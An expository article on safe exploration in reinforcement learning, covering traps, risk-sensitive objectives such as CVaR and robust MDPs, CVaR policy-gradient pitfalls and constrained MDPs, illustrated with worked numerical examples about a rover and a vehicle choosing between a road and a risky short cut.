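# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning when the safe states are not known in advance

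## Learning by trial when some errors cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program or a robot, learns how to act without being shown the correct action. It tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behavior. The agent normally has to take an action to find out its effects, and some actions can do permanent damage. A helicopter that tests a steeper dive, for example, may crash beyond repair. Safe exploration is the study of how an agent can gather the experience it needs while keeping the damage small. The problem is hardest when the safe states are not known in advance, because the agent must then learn which states are dangerous by trial and error, and may enter a dangerous state in the process.

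### States, actions and returns

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action (the dynamics), and the rewards. For a rover on unknown terrain, the state is its position on a grid, the actions are moves north, south, east and west, and the rover earns a reward when it reaches a site worth sampling. A command to drive north moves the rover one cell north on firm ground, but on loose sand the rover may slide east instead, with some unknown probability.

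A policy assigns to each state a probability for each action. What the agent tries to maximise is the expected return, which Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, write as

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the task has no end. It also shrinks distant disasters. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 100 for a fall twenty steps ahead weighs only about 13.5 in the present decision.

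Many tasks break into episodes, such as games or runs through a maze. An episode ends in a terminal state, and the next one begins from a standard starting position however badly the last one went. One of the textbook's examples is a cart that must keep a hinged pole upright. After each failure the pole is returned to vertical and the cart tries again, so dropping the pole does no lasting damage. A rover on another planet spends its whole working life in one continuous run, with no one to set it upright if it tips over or repair what it breaks.

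### Two ways to explore, and a ledge

A "greedy" agent, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value, learns badly. Sutton and Barto ran one on 2,000 randomly generated problems, each offering ten actions with noisy rewards, and it found the best action in only about a third of them. In the others, its first samples of the best action gave low rewards and it never returned to that action.

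The simplest fix is epsilon-greedy exploration. With a small probability ε, the agent picks at random among all its actions, each equally likely; otherwise it acts greedily. With ε = 0.1, it usually found the best action in the same test. Its value estimates converge to the true values because, as the number of steps grows, it tries every action without limit, including one that leads over a ledge.

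Suppose the rover is driving along such a ledge, with the drop to its east. Its greedy choice is always a harmless direction, but 10% of its moves are chosen at random from the four directions (ε = 0.1). The probability of a fall on any one step is 0.1 × ¼ = 0.025. The probability of surviving 100 steps is 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8%, and the rover is more likely than not to have fallen by step 28. Cutting ε to 0.01 raises survival over 100 steps to about 78%, but over 1,000 steps it is again about 8%. A common refinement shrinks ε as 1/t, where t counts the steps. If the rover stays by the ledge, its chance of survival is then about 26% after 100 steps and 8% after 10,000, and it goes to zero in the limit because the shrinking risks still add up to infinity.

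The textbook's version of the ledge is a grid world called cliff walking. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Q-learning and Sarsa, two well-known learning algorithms, behave differently there when both explore with ε = 0.1. Q-learning updates its estimates as though the agent will always choose the best action next, so it learns the shortest path, along the edge, and its random moves occasionally take it over. Sarsa updates on the action the agent actually takes next, including random ones, so it learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid and collects more reward while learning. Sarsa's route is safer, but both algorithms learn about the cliff by falling off it. They can keep learning after a fall because it only brings a penalty and a return to the start.

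*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) presents an algorithm that explores more deliberately than one that acts at random. The agent keeps a complete model of its environment, which initially assumes that every action in every state yields the maximum possible reward and leads to an imaginary state where that reward continues forever. The agent computes the best policy for this model and follows it. Once it has tried an action in a state often enough, it replaces the assumed entry with the observed frequencies and plans again. The proof relies on the fact that an optimal policy for this optimistic model either obtains near-optimal reward in the real environment or has a sufficient probability of reaching something the agent has not yet learned. Because the number of entries to learn is limited, the agent reaches near-optimal behaviour within a number of steps polynomial in the size of the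 problem.

A rover using R-max on the ledge knows three directions well and has never tried east. Its model assigns east the maximum reward forever, which no ordinary patch of known ground can match, so it drives east and falls. This fall is a direct result of its plan, unlike the epsilon-greedy rover's accidental one. R-max also requires many visits before an entry counts as known. The required number includes the term (4NTR/e)³, where N is the number of states, T is the planning horizon in steps, R is the maximum reward and e is the permitted error. With 100 states, a horizon of 50, R = 1 and e = 0.1, that term is 8 × 10¹⁵ visits. The figure comes from a worst-case proof and nobody would run the algorithm with it, but it indicates how far the theory relies on being able to come back and try again.

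In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) count both rules among the common methods that make no attempt to avoid danger. They suspect that exploration methods that commit to one plan over many steps could do more harm than random ones. This seems right for the ledge, because a random walker often steps back from a bad direction, whereas an agent with a plan keeps going.

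### Traps, and why the theory assumes them away

A trap is a state, or a group of states, from which the agent cannot get back to where it was. The foot of the ledge is a trap, and so is a crater whose walls are too steep to climb, even if the rover can still move around the crater floor and find rocks worth studying. An environment is ergodic if the agent can reach every state from every other state by following some policy, which means it can recover from any mistake.

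Brafman and Tennenholtz explain their preference for ergodic environments with an example in which learning starts in a state where one action is right and any other leads somewhere very poor. No algorithm without prior knowledge can guess the right action at once. It also cannot conclude that the action is good until it has tried the others and compared them, which requires returning to the same state many times. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore measure the value of a policy from the worst starting state, and add that their results are mainly interesting where every state can be reached from every other state.

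Because each policy is judged from its worst starting state, their theorem still holds in a world with traps but guarantees almost nothing. If one state is a trap with zero reward and no exit, every policy has a long-run value of zero from its worst starting state, so an agent stuck in the trap meets the guarantee.

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved polynomial bounds on the resources needed to reach near-optimal return. The bounds depend on the mixing time, roughly the number of steps a policy needs before its average reward settles near its long-run value. Brafman and Tennenholtz report that this analysis also assumes ergodicity. Other theorists have tried weaker conditions. In a "recoverable" environment, a notion due to Ryabko and Hutter, the optimal policy is still achievable after any finite run of wrong actions. In a "value-stable"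 environment, the agent can also recover quickly. Neither condition holds if the agent can fall off a ledge and cannot get back up.

This also explains why reinforcement learning could get so far in games and simulators with little attention to the problem. A reset returns the agent from any terminal state to the start, so across episodes an environment with traps behaves like one without them. Without resets, the environment itself has to satisfy the assumption.

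### What the agent does not know, and when safety counts

"Unknown safe states" can mean different things, and a method built for one meaning may be useless for another. Suppose each state s has a number g(s), where g is called the safety function, and s is safe if g(s) is at least a threshold h. For the rover, g(s) might be how many more degrees it can tilt before it rolls over. If the rover knows exactly where each command will take it but not how steep the ground is there, the dynamics are known and g is unknown. If it has an accurate map of slopes from orbit but does not know how its wheels slip on sand, g is known and the dynamics are unknown. It can then tell which states are safe, but not whether its next command will lead to one. The rover may also know neither g nor the dynamics.

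Uncertainty also comes in two kinds, and more data can reduce only one of them. The first is chance in the environment itself. If a gust tips the rover on one crossing in fifty, a thousand crossings will give a good estimate of that rate but will not make the next crossing any safer. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. If the rover is unsure about a dune only because it has never observed it, a few measurements may remove the uncertainty. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call these two kinds inherent uncertainty and parameter uncertainty. An agent has reason to investigate epistemic uncertainty, carefully and from a safe position, but it can respond to chance only by keeping away or accepting the risk. If it measures its uncertainty as a single number, it cannot tell which kind it faces.

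García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as covering constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", so a method can count as safe even if it violates them during learning. A team that trains a helicopter controller through ten thousand simulated crashes may end with an excellent policy, and the crashes don't matter if only the final policy is judged. The 2009 Reinforcement Learning Competition had a helicopter task of this sort, scored on performance after the learning phase. For the rover, every step of learning happens on the real machine, so a violation, an occasion on which it breaks the safety constraint, counts whether it happens on step 3 or step 3 million. The literature often uses the word "safe" for both kinds of result.

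### Judging a state without visiting it

If the agent is not allowed to enter a dangerous state to learn that it is dangerous, it needs a way to judge the safety of states it has not visited. These judgments rely mostly on two mathematical ideas.

One is Lipschitz continuity, which puts a speed limit on a function. A safety function g is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if, for any two states x and y,

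|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y),

where d is the distance between them. Suppose the rover measures 15 degrees of tilt to spare where it stands, needs at least h = 5, and knows that the margin changes by at most L = 2 degrees per metre. Then the margin cannot fall below 5 within (15 − 5)/2 = 5 metres, and the rover can declare everything inside that circle safe without having been there. A sheer ledge is the case this rules out, since there the margin vanishes within a hand's breadth and no modest L holds. The measurement comes from the agent, but L has to come from somewhere else.

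The other idea is the confidence interval. Measurements are noisy, so the rover's estimate is something like "15 degrees, give or take 3". A 95% interval is a range computed by a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of cases. A cautious rover uses the lower end, 12 degrees, which shrinks its safe circle to (12 − 5)/2 = 3.5 metres. Further measurements narrow the interval and widen the circle. Methods that build up a certified safe set, the states that the agent has so far inferred to be safe with high probability, repeat this step.

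An agent that relies on 100 separate 95% intervals should expect about five of them to be wrong, and if the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 hold is about 0.6%. To be 95% sure that all of them hold, it is enough for each one to hold with probability 99.95%. This requires wider intervals, which make the circles smaller, so exploration is a good deal slower under a guarantee that covers the whole of learning than under one that covers a single step.

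### The families of methods

In practice, engineers often avoid the problem by programming the controller in advance to respond to known dangers. A robot helicopter, for example, can have a fixed routine that overrides the learned policy and gains height whenever the ground is too near. Amodei and colleagues grant that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, but they doubt that anyone could list in advance every way an agent might wreck a power grid. They also point out that avoiding danger sometimes takes little knowledge, just as a person who wants to learn about tigers needs to know almost nothing about them to prefer buying a book to buying a tiger.

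They then sketch six general routes. Risk-sensitive criteria replace expected return with an objective that maximises the worst case, keeps the probability of a very bad result small, or penalises variance. They noted in 2016 that researchers had not tested these criteria with deep neural networks. Expert demonstrations can reduce the need to explore, or supply a baseline from which the agent deviates only slightly. In simulation, the agent can crash without doing harm, but some real exploration will probably remain necessary because a simulator cannot capture every complex situation.

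Bounded exploration is closer to the rover's situation. If part of the state space is safe, and even the worst action inside it is recoverable or limited in its harm, the agent can explore freely there. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a quadcopter flying high enough that a human or another controller has time to rescue it, whatever it tries. The height needed depends on the rescuer. A quadcopter that loses all thrust falls about 20 metres in two seconds, ignoring drag. If the rescuer takes those two seconds to react and can then brake at one g, the quadcopter needs another 20 metres to stop. The free zone therefore starts around 40 metres up, and whoever sets that boundary has to know the reaction time and braking force beforehand. With a model of the dynamics, the agent can also predict whether an action will take it out of the zone.

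Trusted policy oversight replaces the fixed zone with a rule that the agent may take any action from which a trusted policy could recover. For example, an agent flying an aircraft may dive towards the ground as long as the trusted policy could pull out in time. Under human oversight, the agent asks a person to approve doubtful actions, but it may have too many questions or need the answers too quickly. It must therefore judge which actions are risky enough to ask about, and it needs something safe to do while it waits.

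García and Fernández's survey divides safe reinforcement learning methods into two groups. The first changes the optimality criterion, using worst-case, risk-sensitive or constrained objectives, or measures borrowed from finance. The second keeps the objective and changes how the agent explores, either by drawing on outside knowledge (a good starting policy, demonstrations or a teacher's advice) or by using a measure of risk to choose actions. García and Fernández acknowledge that the groups overlap, because an agent with a different objective will also explore differently. For instance, a rule that the agent must remain able to return to its starting state is formally a constraint on the objective, but its effect is to limit exploration.

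The division is still useful because the two halves fail differently during learning. Changing the objective can greatly change the final policy. In an example from Heger that the survey reproduces, one policy has an expected return of 311 and another 310, apart from a small term common to both, but the first can return as little as 44 while the second never returns less than 310. An agent that maximises the worst case chooses the second and gives up one point of expected return. But it has to know those numbers before it can choose. García and Fernández argue that an agent cannot wholly avoid undesirable states in a high-risk environment without outside knowledge, because it would have to visit such a state before it could label it undesirable. They direct this argument at Geibel and Wysotzki's risk-sensitive method, which penalises the probability of ending in an error state. The agent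 learns that probability from experience, so the helicopter has to crash repeatedly before the agent can estimate it.

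## Objectives that weigh the worst outcomes

An agent that maximises expected return weights every outcome, including a rare disaster, only by its probability. Other criteria give bad outcomes more weight. Suppose a vehicle can take a safe road, which always returns 5, or a short cut, which returns 10 on 97% of trips and −100 on the other 3%, when the vehicle is wrecked. The expected return of the short cut is 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 = 6.7, which is higher than 5, so an agent that maximises expected return always takes the short cut and is wrecked about once in 33 trips.

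### Scoring a gamble with known odds

The minimax criterion, which Heger studied in 1994 and Coraluppi and Marcus in 1999, scores a policy by the worst return it can produce:

max over π of min over w ∈ Ω(π) of R(w)

where π is a policy, Ω(π) is the set of all trajectories that can occur under it, and R(w) is the return of trajectory w. The short cut scores −100 and the road 5, so the agent takes the road. It would do the same if a wreck had a probability of one in a billion, since no probability appears in the formula.

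Heger also gave a learning rule for this criterion. It resembles Q-learning, but a minimum takes the place of the running average:

Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ max over a′ of Q̂(s′, a′) )

where r is the reward just received and s′ the next state. If the estimates start high, they can only fall. The estimate for the short cut stays at 10 through every uneventful trip, drops to −100 at the first wreck and never recovers. An agent using this rule therefore learns the worst case by living through it. García and Fernández report that Gaskett tested the rule in a cliff world with random slips and found a pessimism so extreme that it could do more harm than good. Gaskett's own compromise averages the best and the worst next action. With equal weights the agent was about as pessimistic as before, although it did reach the goal in some runs.

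A second criterion, the probability of entering an error state, looks only at how often things go wrong. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, a paper that first appeared in 2005, write this risk as

ρ(s) = E[ c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … ]

where s is the starting state, cᵢ is 1 if the agent enters an error state at step i and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends at the first error. They look for good policies whose risk stays below a threshold set by the user, and their algorithm does this by weighing value against risk, as in E[R] − βρ. They applied it to a feed tank with random inflows upstream of a distillation column. The short cut has ρ = 0.03, so a threshold of 5% admits it and a threshold of 1% rules it out. In the weighted form, the agent switches to the road once β exceeds 1.7/0.03, or about 57. Such a threshold is closely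 related to a cost budget, in which the designer limits expected cost instead of a probability.

An older approach penalises the variance of the return, but García and Fernández point out that this penalises unexpectedly high returns as well as low ones. Suppose a lottery road returns 5 with probability 0.97 and 115 with probability 0.03. It is never worse than the safe road, which always returns 5, but its variance is about 352, the same as that of the short cut. An agent that maximises E[R] − 0.01 × Var(R) scores the lottery road at about 4.8 and the safe road at 5, so it chooses the safe road.

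Percentile criteria depend on one point in the distribution of returns. The α-quantile, called value at risk (VaR) in finance, is the return that separates the worst fraction α of outcomes from the rest. The 10% quantile of the short cut is 10, because only 3% of trips go badly. An agent that maximises this quantile takes the short cut, and would still do so if the penalty for a wreck were a million. In *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, Luo and Delage (2026) give this insensitivity as their reason for not optimising a single quantile on its own.

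Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For the short cut at α = 0.1, the worst tenth of trips consists of the 3% that end in a wreck and another 7% that go normally, so

CVaR = (0.03 × (−100) + 0.07 × 10) / 0.10 = −23

and the agent takes the road. Many papers write CVaR as E[R | R ≤ q], where q is the α-quantile. That is correct for continuous returns but fails here. The quantile is 10, every trip returns 10 or less, and the formula gives back the plain average of 6.7. A definition that works in both cases is

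CVaR = max over y of { y − (1/α) E[max(y − R, 0)] }

The maximum lies at y = q = 10, which gives 10 − 33 = −23 again.

The level α sets where CVaR falls between two criteria already described. At α = 1, CVaR is the expected return, and at α = 0.03 or below it is the worst case, −100. In between, the short cut scores 10 − 3.3/α, which equals 5 at α = 0.66. So an agent with α = 0.7 takes the short cut and one with α = 0.6 takes the road, and the mathematics does not determine which α is right.

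### When the odds are uncertain too

A robust MDP drops the assumption that the transition probabilities are known exactly. The designer supplies an uncertainty set U(s, a) for each state and action, containing every distribution over next states that might be the true one. Nilim and El Ghaoui, and separately Iyengar, showed around 2005 how to plan with such sets. The usual tool for planning is the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted average value of the next state. The robust version takes that average under the least favourable distribution in the set:

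V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ min over P ∈ U(s, a) of Σ P(s′)V(s′) ]

The minimum applies to each state and action separately. This keeps the computation manageable, but it can combine a worst case for sand with a worst case for gravel when no single condition of the tyres could produce both.

Applying CVaR at every step is equivalent to robust planning over all distributions that inflate no outcome's probability by more than a factor of 1/α, a fact used in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025). With α = 0.1, the wreck can become ten times as likely, so its probability rises from 0.03 to 0.30 and the expected value falls to 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23. An agent that optimises the 10% CVaR is therefore protected against probabilities that are wrong by up to a factor of ten, but not against a disaster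 to which its model assigns probability zero, because a tenfold increase leaves that probability at zero.

Static CVaR measures risk once, over the total return of an episode, whereas iterated CVaR measures it at every step, over the remaining return. Deng and colleagues describe the iterated form as more cautious, since static CVaR can let an agent visit a catastrophic state as long as the total return remains acceptable. The iterated form also has a simpler solution, a fixed rule that depends only on the current state, while the best policy for static CVaR generally depends on the rewards collected so far.

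Either the static or the iterated form can be more cautious, depending on the problem. Suppose the vehicle must pass two bends, each with a 3% chance of a mishap, and α = 0.1. If one mishap is enough to wreck the vehicle, the static criterion puts a weight of 59% on a wreck and the iterated one 51%. If it takes both mishaps to wreck it, the static weight is 0.9% and the iterated weight 9%. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) uses the static form partly because the iterated one is hard to interpret and can be too conservative or too optimistic.

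Robust planning guards against the worst member of the set, however implausible. Delage and Mannor's percentile criterion is milder. It treats the expected return itself as a random quantity, because the agent is unsure which MDP it is in, and requires

P( E[R] ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − ε

so that the policy achieves an expected return of at least y with confidence 1 − ε. Say the agent thinks that the wreck probability p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The expected return of the short cut is 10 − 110p. With 90% confidence p is at most 0.18, so the agent can count on only −9.8 and takes the road. The short cut beats the road only if p is below 4.5%, and the agent gives that a probability of 23%.

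### Training a policy on its worst episodes

In a small problem with known odds, a planner can compute these scores directly. For larger problems the usual method is policy gradient. The policy is a function with adjustable parameters θ, often a neural network, and after each batch of episodes the algorithm shifts θ so that actions followed by high returns become more probable. In the version for static CVaR, which Tamar and colleagues published in 2015, the agent runs N episodes, finds the return q̂ that marks off the worst fraction α of them, discards all the others and moves θ in the direction

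(1/αN) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − q̂) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where the first sum covers only the αN worst episodes and the second covers the steps within each. The factor Rᵢ − q̂ is never positive. The update therefore makes the actions in bad episodes less probable, more strongly the worse the episode was, and never directly reinforces an action that went well.

Small batches make this unreliable. With α = 0.1 and a batch of 20 episodes, only the two worst count. If all 20 took the short cut, there is a 54% chance that none ended in a wreck, in which case every return is 10 and the gradient is zero. If 19 took the short cut without a wreck and one took the road, the road trip is the worst episode in the batch, and the update makes the policy less likely to take the road.

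Larger batches reduce the noise slowly. Over 100 trips along the short cut with k wrecks, the estimated 10% CVaR is 10 − 11k. The average number of wrecks is three, but one or five would not be unusual, and would give estimates of −1 or −45. The estimated expected return from the same trips is 10 − 1.1k, so each wreck changes it a tenth as much. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the problem in terms of effective sample size, which is only αN for a batch of N episodes and a tail of size α. At α = 0.01, an agent needs 40,000 episodes to get 400 useful ones, while a risk-neutral agent needs only 400.

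The theoretical bounds are harsher. For iterated CVaR, Deng and colleagues prove that 1/α² growth in the number of samples is sufficient and that roughly 1/α growth is necessary. Going from a 10% tail to a 1% tail thus multiplies the number of samples needed by between ten and a hundred. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, claim a lower bound that also grows as 1/α², though it depends less on how far ahead the agent looks. This would close the gap between the sufficient and necessary growth rates for very small α. But in a single-step choice like the short cut, the number of samples needed grows only as 1/α if wrecks keep the same share of the tail, so the extra factor of 1/α would have to come from the recursion over many steps. The claim deserves independent checking before anyone builds on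 it.

For the pure worst case, Mortensen and Talebi prove that no fixed number of samples is enough. They compare a world where an action always leads to a good state with one where it has a tiny probability of leading to a bad state. The worst-case values differ by a large fixed amount however small that probability is, but for any N, it can be small enough that N good outcomes in a row don't reliably distinguish the two worlds. On the short cut, the worst case is −100 if the wreck rate is one in a billion and 10 if it is zero, and a thousand clean trips are consistent with both rates.

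The difficulty disappears if the designer knows a lower bound, p_min, on the probability of every possible transition. Deng and colleagues show that about 1/p_min samples for each state and action are then enough, up to a logarithmic factor. For example, a designer who knows that wrecks happen either never or on at least 3% of trips can find out which is true with a few hundred trips. However, the designer must know the bound beforehand, because it cannot be inferred from the data.

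These sample counts all depend on having a simulator that returns a next state for any state and action on request. With a real vehicle, 1,000 trips along the shortcut would cause about 30 wrecks.

### Blindness to success

Besides wasting them, discarding the better episodes can make CVaR training ignore the strategy it is supposed to find. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this in a maze with a goal worth 16 points. Each step deducts a point, up to a total of 32. The shortest path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. This path has a higher average return than the long way round, but a lower 5% CVaR.

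The standard algorithm never learned the long path. In some batches the agent took it in up to half of the episodes, but those episodes did well and so were never among the worst 5% that the algorithm learned from. In most training steps, all of the worst episodes had met neither the guard nor the goal and had the same return, −32. The factor Rᵢ − q̂ was then zero for all of them, and the policy stopped changing.

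Greenberg and colleagues call a flat stretch at the bottom of the return distribution a tail barrier, and prove a bound on an agent's chance of escaping it. If a fraction β of episodes share the same lowest return, with β greater than α, the probability of escaping within n training steps is at most n·exp(−2N(β − α)²), where N is the batch size. For β = 0.25, α = 0.05, batches of 400 and a million steps, this is at most about one in 80 million. The bound explains why longer training does not help, and larger batches only lower it.

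The CeSoR algorithm changes CVaR training in two ways. It starts with α = 1, so that the agent learns from all episodes, and gradually lowers α to its target. It also uses a sampler to make bad conditions more frequent, and reweights the episodes to correct for this. In the maze, for example, the sampler makes the guard appear more often or charge more. Both changes were necessary there. With the gradual α alone, the agent settled on the short path, and with the sampler alone, it remained blind to successful strategies. In a driving game where the agent follows an erratic car, with α = 0.01, CeSoR cut the CVaR cost by 28% relative to the baselines. Plain CVaR training did worse on CVaR than an agent that ignored risk.

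CeSoR needs some control over the training conditions, which it uses to make training more dangerous. This does no harm in a simulator, but on a real road it would mean seeking out the times and places where crashes are most likely.

Mead and colleagues avoid that requirement. Their method, Return Capping, keeps every episode, lowers any return above a cap C to C, and maximises the average of the capped returns, min(R, C). They prove that the resulting policy is optimal for CVaR if C equals the α-quantile of the best CVaR policy. For the vehicle at α = 0.1, the best policy is to take the road, so C = 5. The short cut then scores 0.97 × 5 − 3 = 1.85 and loses. With a cap of 10, the short cut scores 6.7 and wins. Any cap between 5 and about 8.2 makes the road win in this example.

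The correct cap depends on the policy that the agent is trying to find, so the algorithm estimates it during training and never lets it fall below a minimum that the designer chooses. In a harder version of the guarded maze, all six runs of Return Capping found the long path, while none of the six runs of plain CVaR policy gradient reached the goal. A baseline that combines CVaR with PPO found the long path in two of six runs. The choice of minimum cap affected the results considerably. Setting it to the theoretically correct value gave the worst results in the mazes, apparently because the agent settled on the short path before it had discovered the long one. In a simulated moon landing, the best setting required training a risk-neutral policy first, which took 400,000 steps.

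Luo and Delage start from the fact that CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below α. They add that average to the objective as a second term:

(1 − ω) CVaR + ω · (average of the quantiles from 0 to α)

The two terms are mathematically equal, so the goal does not change. But quantiles can be calculated recursively from one state to the next, like an ordinary value function, and an agent can learn them from every episode, including the good ones. Over ten runs per task, with batches of only 20 episodes, the combined method quickly found the long path in a maze of the same kind. Plain CVaR training failed there, and Return Capping reached high returns but did not always choose the safer path. In the moon-landing task, which gave a noisy bonus for landing on the right, only the combined method came close to landing on the left every time. Luo and Delage leave open whether their quantile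 update converges from an arbitrary starting point, and suggest reducing ω to zero during training to switch to plain CVaR training.

These are real improvements in sample efficiency, although the tests favour them. Luo and Delage modified their tasks to make cautious behaviour easy to recognise, and left out two standard walking tasks where it was hard to recognise. The danger in their tasks is mostly a noisy reward in one region, which the agent can enter again in later episodes. This kind of training can produce a cautious policy, but the agent is not cautious while it learns.

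### Odds that the agent never learns

All of these criteria rank policies once someone supplies the probabilities of the outcomes, or a range for them, but they give the agent no safe way to learn those probabilities. Learning them from experience requires the agent to have accidents, and an agent that is cautious from the start may never learn them.

Suppose the vehicle's designers know only that the wreck probability on the short cut lies between 0 and 0.2. A robust agent evaluates the short cut at the worst value in that range, where the expected return is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. The road returns 5, so the agent takes it. Driving on the road yields no information about the short cut, so the range stays the same and the agent makes the same choice on the next trip. If the true probability is 0, the short cut would return 10, and the agent gives up 5 points per trip for as long as it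 operates.

A robust agent sees no value in test drives even if it plans ahead, because it judges a plan for learning by the worst case as well. If p is 0.2, every test drive loses 17 points on average compared with the road, and the agent learns only that it should have stayed on the road. An agent that averages over its uncertainty may decide differently. If it considers all values of p from 0 to 0.2 equally likely and expects to make thousands of trips, some test drives are worthwhile, since there is a 23% chance of finding something better than the road. But it expects a wreck on one test drive in ten, and if a wreck ends the vehicle's working life, there are no later trips that could benefit from what it learned.

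The best defense of the robust agent is that its range is too wide and data from elsewhere can narrow it. The agent will take the short cut once the upper end of the range falls below 4.5%. If other drivers have made 65 trips along it without a wreck, the 95% upper confidence limit is just below this threshold, and the agent can switch without having taken any risk itself. An agent can also be cautious without using a range with fixed limits. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) gives an algorithm that samples models from a probability distribution over the unknown parameters, computes the policy's loss under each, and follows the gradient of the CVaR across models. As more data narrow the distribution, the worst sampled models become less extreme, and the agent gives up less return for its caution. Worst-case planning over learned dynamics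 applies the same reasoning to whole models of how a system moves.

This reply is sound, but it moves the risk to whoever collects the data. If the true rate is 0.2, the drivers who attempt those 65 trips will have about 13 wrecks. The data must also describe the situation the agent will face. If all 65 trips were made in dry weather and the slope becomes slick in the rain, the rate on a wet day may still be 0.2. The agent's narrowed range would then exclude the true rate, and the agent would take the short cut with an expected return of −12.

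## Limits on expected cost: constrained Markov decision processes

A penalty of −100 for a wreck sets an exchange rate between wrecks and time saved, and an agent that maximises return will trade at that rate. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two apart. Each step yields a reward r and a separate cost c, and the agent solves

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost and d is the budget. The standard account of the theory is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. The cost might count collisions, energy used or minutes spent near a ledge, and a problem can have several costs, each with its own budget.

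### Solving a CMDP when the dynamics are known

Suppose the vehicle earns 5 for a trip by the road, 10 for a trip by the short cut and nothing for a trip that ends in a wreck, and a wreck has a cost of 1. The short cut then has an expected reward of 9.7 and an expected cost of 0.03, and the road has 5 and 0. Let the limit d be 0.01, or one wreck per 100 trips. Always taking the short cut would exceed this limit by a factor of three. The best policy takes the short cut at random on a third of trips, for an expected reward of about 6.6. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a CMDP may not. The Bellman equation also fails, because whether the agent can take a risk in one state without exceeding the limit depends on the risks it takes in others.

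With known dynamics, linear programming still finds the answer. The unknowns are visit frequencies: x(s, a) is the expected (discounted) number of times the agent takes action a in state s. Expected return and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so the problem becomes

maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d

and, for every state s′, Σ over a of x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ over s, a of P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a)

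with no frequency below zero. Here μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The last condition makes arrivals match departures, since the agent can act in s′ only as often as it starts there or comes from somewhere else. To turn the solution into a policy, the agent picks action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, ·).

The program grows quickly. If an episode has a fixed number of steps, each step needs its own set of frequencies, so a grid of 10,000 cells with four actions and 1,000 steps has 40 million unknowns. Larger problems usually call for the Lagrangian form:

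min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of { J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d) }

The multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost. For a fixed λ, the inner problem is an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, which any reinforcement learning algorithm can attempt. In a CMDP this form has the same optimal value as the original problem, so a correct λ exists. For the vehicle it is 4.7/0.03, or about 157 per wreck. The earlier penalty of −100 corresponds to λ = 100, which is too low, so the agent always takes the short cut, whereas at λ = 200 it never does.

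Primal-dual algorithms learn the price by repeating one update:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C(π) − d))

where η is a step size and π is the current policy. Overspending raises the price and underspending lowers it. Suppose λ starts at 0, η = 100 and the agent can measure expected costs exactly. The short cut exceeds the budget by 0.02, so each update adds 2 to the price, and the agent needs 79 updates to pass 157. If it drives 100 trips between updates, it has about 237 wrecks in that time, when the budget allowed 79. It then settles into a cycle of two updates on the road and one on the short cut. The average cost over the cycle is exactly 0.01, although neither of the two policies has that cost.

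### What a budget on the average permits

A policy that has a 1% chance of incurring a cost of 100 in each episode, and otherwise incurs none, has an expected cost of 1 per episode and so meets a budget of d = 1. If a cost of 100 means a destroyed machine, the chance of getting through 1,000 episodes without destroying one is about one in 23,000.

During learning, there is a second loophole. A learner that alternates between a policy with expected cost 0 and one with expected cost 2 spends 1 on average, yet breaks the budget every other episode. Many papers measure total excess cost as

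max(0, Σ (J_C(πₖ) − d))

where the sum runs over episodes k. After 1,000 episodes the alternating learner has a total of 0. If the maximum goes inside the sum, so that cheap episodes cannot pay for expensive ones, its total is 500. Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, call this second measure "strong". They credit Efroni and colleagues with the first algorithm, in 2020, whose strong excess grows more slowly than the number of episodes. It can still grow forever. A total that rises with the square root of the number of episodes is 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million. Nor does the strong measure close the first loophole, because a policy with a 1% chance of disaster and an expected cost of 1 has no excess in any episode.

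A constraint on probability limits rare disasters directly, for instance by requiring that the probability of an episode costing more than d is at most 0.1%. A limit on expected cost has the same effect if the expected cost is the probability of entering an error state, which Geibel and Wysotzki call ρ. If ρ is limited to d = 0.01, the agent may still fail an average of ten times in 1,000 episodes.

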